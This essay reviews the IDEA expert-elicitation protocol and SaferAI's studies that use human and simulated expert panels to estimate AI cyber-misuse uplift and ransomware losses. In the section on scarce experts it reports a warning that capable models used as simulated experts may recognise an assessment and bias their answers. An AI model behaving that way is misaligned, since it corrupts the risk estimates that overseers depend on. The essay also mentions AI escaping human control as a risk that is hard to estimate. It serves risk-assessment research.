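The developers ran these tests themselves. Burgman co-wrote the reef, tournament and repliCATS studies, each with at least one of Hemming, Hanea, Wintle and McBride. However, IARPA set the questions for the American groups, and the repliCATS facilitators did not know which findings had replicated. The repliCATS researchers registered their main hypotheses after collecting the data, but the author who registered them had not seen the data. A test by people with no stake in the protocol would still be more convincing.

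It would be even more useful to compare IDEA with its rivals using the same experts and questions. In 2021, Hanea and colleagues knew of no adequately large experiment that compared IDEA, the Sheffield framework and the classical model. They mention a 2020 study by Williams and colleagues that compared the Sheffield framework with mathematical combination, but it had only three experts. In the IARPA tournament, a contest between teams, the winning team's forecasters gave single probabilities without bounds. Bounds are evidently not essential for good forecasts, but the teams differed in too many other ways for the result to show which protocol is better.

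The tests also covered short periods. The last reef measurements came in about seven months after the first round, and most tournament questions resolved within a year. The replication results already existed. An expert who estimates next season's water temperature well has recent data and a familiar system to work from, but may have neither for an event decades away.

Few of the questions concerned very unlikely events, and the Brier score is a poor test of forecasts for such events anyway. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores practically zero. That difference would be negligible in an overall score of 0.09, so a group could overestimate rare risks ten-thousandfold and still score very well. To tell which forecast was more accurate, researchers would need several hundred comparable events, enough that those with a true 1% chance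 would happen a few times.

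## How the protocol has been applied to AI risk

The IDEA protocol had links to research on global catastrophes before anyone applied it to AI. Bonnie Wintle, who co-wrote the 2018 guide with four others, was by then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. In 2020, researchers from CSER and elsewhere used IDEA for a horizon scan of bioengineering, which identified important emerging issues but did not estimate their likelihood. Alexandru Marcoci, also of CSER, moved from structured elicitation to AI risk and co-wrote a pilot study on the marginal risk of language models, which is the risk they add to what attackers can already do without them.

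The main published applications to AI come from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. AI companies usually test what a model can do and add safeguards once it passes some threshold. SaferAI's researchers object that a test score does not show how much harm the model would cause. Estimating that harm requires an estimate of uplift, the increase in the likelihood or scale of a harm when an attacker has access to the AI system. Data on uplift are scarce, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes using IDEA, and cites the nuclear industry's long use of expert elicitation. The goal is to produce estimates such as that a model with a certain score will probably add more than a billion dollars to annual losses. SaferAI also intends the method for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

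### A two-hour pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) describes SaferAI's first trial. In its scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large company to steal data or money. The experts estimated the chance that the group would succeed at one step, making and deploying malicious software. They started from a 25% chance without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in the study that Marcoci co-wrote.

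The experts then looked at five exercises from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 computer-security exercises that measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise was the hardest its language model could solve. Seven experts, working in two groups, answered all the questions. Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

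The individual answers are more revealing than these ranges. The table shows the final estimates in each group.

| Fastest human time on the hardest exercise the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The groups' estimates started close together and moved apart. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought the exercises were too tidy to be good evidence about real operations, which involve many connected problems at once. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on an exercise's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network.

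The researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. The last three rows of the table are based on only five people, three in group A and two in group B. On the hardest exercise, none of the five gave a final answer between 40% and 65%. If only one group had met, the estimate would have been about 72% or about 38%, depending on which group it was, and the experts would have seemed to agree.

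The timetable probably contributed to the split. Each group discussed one exercise before estimating the next, so in later exercises even the private estimates made before discussion reflected earlier discussions. The guide avoids this by placing all the private estimates before any discussion, and it allows about two weeks for them. The pilot's participants had seven and a half minutes per exercise to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. They gave single probabilities without bounds. They also saw the 25% figure before making any estimates, which could have anchored their answers, though it is hard to estimate an increase without a starting point.

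The question left room for interpretation. Participants asked how well the company defended itself, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. The discussion seems to have helped correct at least one error. For the easiest exercise, an expert in group B first answered 75%, perhaps giving the chance of failure by mistake, and changed it to 30% after seeing the others' answers.

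### From separate estimates to annual losses

SaferAI followed the guide more closely in its next study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked human experts about one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. They approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The experts answered four-step questions in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then estimated again.

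The ransomware model had ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. This was well above the guide's limit of 20 to 30 questions. Mistakes are easy to make in an exercise that takes up to a month of part-time work. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked that baseline, and another gave the same answer at all five levels.

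The researchers also examined whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average. If people with equal access to the evidence disagree, someone far from the average arguably has reason to be less sure. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts tended to give wider ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did. The correlation does not measure calibration, because a confident dissenter may be right and the rest of the group wrong.

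The model calculates annual losses from the estimates by multiplying four numbers: how many criminal groups make this kind of attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Attackers have to complete several steps, so the chance of success is the product of the experts' estimates for each step, which assume that the previous step succeeded.

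Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in losses. The expected loss is then $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four numbers by half, the loss rises about fivefold, to roughly $51 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so experts who overestimate every factor by half will overestimate the total about fivefold.

The experts gave ranges, so the researchers fit a probability distribution to each expert's answer for each factor. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of annual losses. This is in effect linear pooling, so disagreement between the experts widens that distribution.

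The distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year. A few enormous attacks may account for much of the total damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to estimate intuitively, and recommend modelling them separately.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a small test of the specialists' review of its baseline figures, which the researchers drew from past incidents. The team falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that at least one specialist was checking the numbers, but spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

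In seven of the nine scenarios, modeled expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. The researchers put the best scores then at 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws. AI has advanced a great deal since. An analyst can account for this by looking up a newer model's score and reading off the experts' estimate for that level. But the highest level the experts considered is a model that solves the whole benchmark, and beyond that point the scores cannot distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

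### Simulated experts

Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by prompting a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer the elicitation questions as five specialists with different backgrounds in security. Averaging their answers for a second round made little difference, so the team used only one round, with no discussion. One human specialist reviewed the results for implausible values.

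To test whether this was a reasonable substitute, the researchers ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario too. For probabilities, their answers were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, their answers were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps became large when the estimates were multiplied together, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total losses was in some cases more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, and sometimes predicted *less* uplift from a more capable AI system.

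Some of the results are probably artefacts. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce expected losses. The simulated experts' rationales were that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

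*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026; Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware study) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. The researchers hid an AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks and two leading models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems. When the researchers withheld the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise, so the panels were using knowledge about the systems and not just patterns in the numbers.

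The ranges were much less reliable than the best guesses, and contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. As with performance weighting, the test questions may also differ too much from the real ones. Predicting one benchmark score from many others may have little in common with predicting how many criminals will take up a new tool.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated both SaferAI elicitations, with two rounds and written feedback between them. On the pilot's questions, the panel that used GPT-5.1 differed from human group A by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. On the ransomware questions, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the humans' for probabilities but not for numbers of attackers and attempts. Their estimates of ransom payments were also far too low, because most of the simulated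 experts multiplied the briefing's average payment of $550,000 by its 30% chance that a victim pays. The question was about the size of a payment when one is made. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level.

This is a good argument for testing questions on simulated panels before putting them to people. The panels are less convincing as a source of varied opinion. Different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback. The same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after feedback. Five roles on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and most of the agreement they reach adds no information.

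### Scarce experts and missing outcomes

A useful panel for these questions needs people who understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and few people do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop discussion of this shortage with 22 experts. One suggestion was to use superforecasters, who have done as well as specialists on some forecasting questions. Others doubted that this performance would carry over to technical questions about how much an AI capability helps with one step of an attack. The shortage may ease as more specialists use AI in their own work.

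Simulated experts are the cheapest answer to the shortage of experts, but using them is circular because the systems producing the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise that they are being used in an assessment and give biased answers. They suggest combining simulated experts with human oversight, which would at least give people a chance to notice bias. Policymakers may also be slower to trust an estimate that no human expert has endorsed.

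A harder problem is the lack of outcomes to check the estimates against. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model cannot be validated without outcomes, yet these models are meant to help prevent those outcomes. Even when outcomes are common, as with cyberattacks, victims often don't disclose them, and reports seldom record whether AI played a part. The baseline also becomes less certain as more attackers use AI, because it is harder to observe what they could have done without it.

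SaferAI replies that parts of a model can still be tested. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without AI, and an elicitation team could publish its prediction before the results are in. The method paper also mentions a prediction that security firms could check: once AI systems solve all of BountyBench, one kind of ransomware attack should become noticeably more frequent per criminal group. The model needs revision if this increase does not appear, but even if it does, its cause will be uncertain because AI systems and defences keep changing at the same time. Uplift studies can test only systems that already exist, and nobody can run a realistic one on a government's elite hackers.

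Analysts can also vary each factor to see how much the total changes. If the total barely changes, an error in that factor matters little. This helps them decide which factors the experts should spend time on, but it doesn't show whether the model is accurate.

### Whether to split the risk into steps

SaferAI's approach assumes that experts do better when they estimate a risk piece by piece. It may be more accurate to describe an AI system to them and ask directly what annual losses to expect. An expert answering that question can take into account that profitable attacks attract more attackers and that heavy losses make companies spend more on defence. The ransomware model instead treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success and leaves out any new defences.

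The case for splitting a risk into steps is that narrow questions are easier to answer, and the answers show which step contributes most to the risk and so where a safeguard would help most. A single figure for annual losses cannot show this. According to the method paper, splitting also has drawbacks, since any list of steps will miss some routes to the same harm, and experts may imagine different routes when they estimate each step. Some workshop participants also doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can make results look more precise than they are.

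Splitting a risk estimate into steps can also hide disagreement. If experts agree on every step but would give very different totals, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the organisers decide when they build the model. A team could check for this by asking the same panel for the steps and for the total. If the total calculated from the steps differed widely from the one given directly, the experts could discuss what the model had left out.

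### Whether to use probabilities at all

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, questions the use of probabilities for the most extreme AI risks. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) distinguishes randomness from ignorance with the example of a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. If you had to give one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but this number would not show that half the die is unknown.

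An estimate of 25% for human extinction could come from someone who has strong evidence and thinks the odds are one in four, or from someone who has almost no evidence either way. Lohn proposes asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it, and treating the remainder as ignorance.

Individual answers to IDEA's three-step question partly show how experts' uncertainty differs, even when their best estimates match. One expert might give a lower bound of 20%, an upper bound of 30% and a best estimate of 25%, while another gives 1%, 95% and 25%. But such bounds do not directly measure the strength of the evidence, and Lohn cautions that belief and plausibility cannot always serve as the lower and upper limits of a probability.

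The objection applies less to SaferAI's studies than to estimates of extinction. Lohn accepts that probability methods often suit cyber intrusions, because intrusions are common enough to provide statistics and analysts can trace how they unfold. There is no such record for an AI system escaping human control, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that a baseline without AI does not apply to that case in the same way. A panel estimating that risk would lack the historical figures that the ransomware experts started from.
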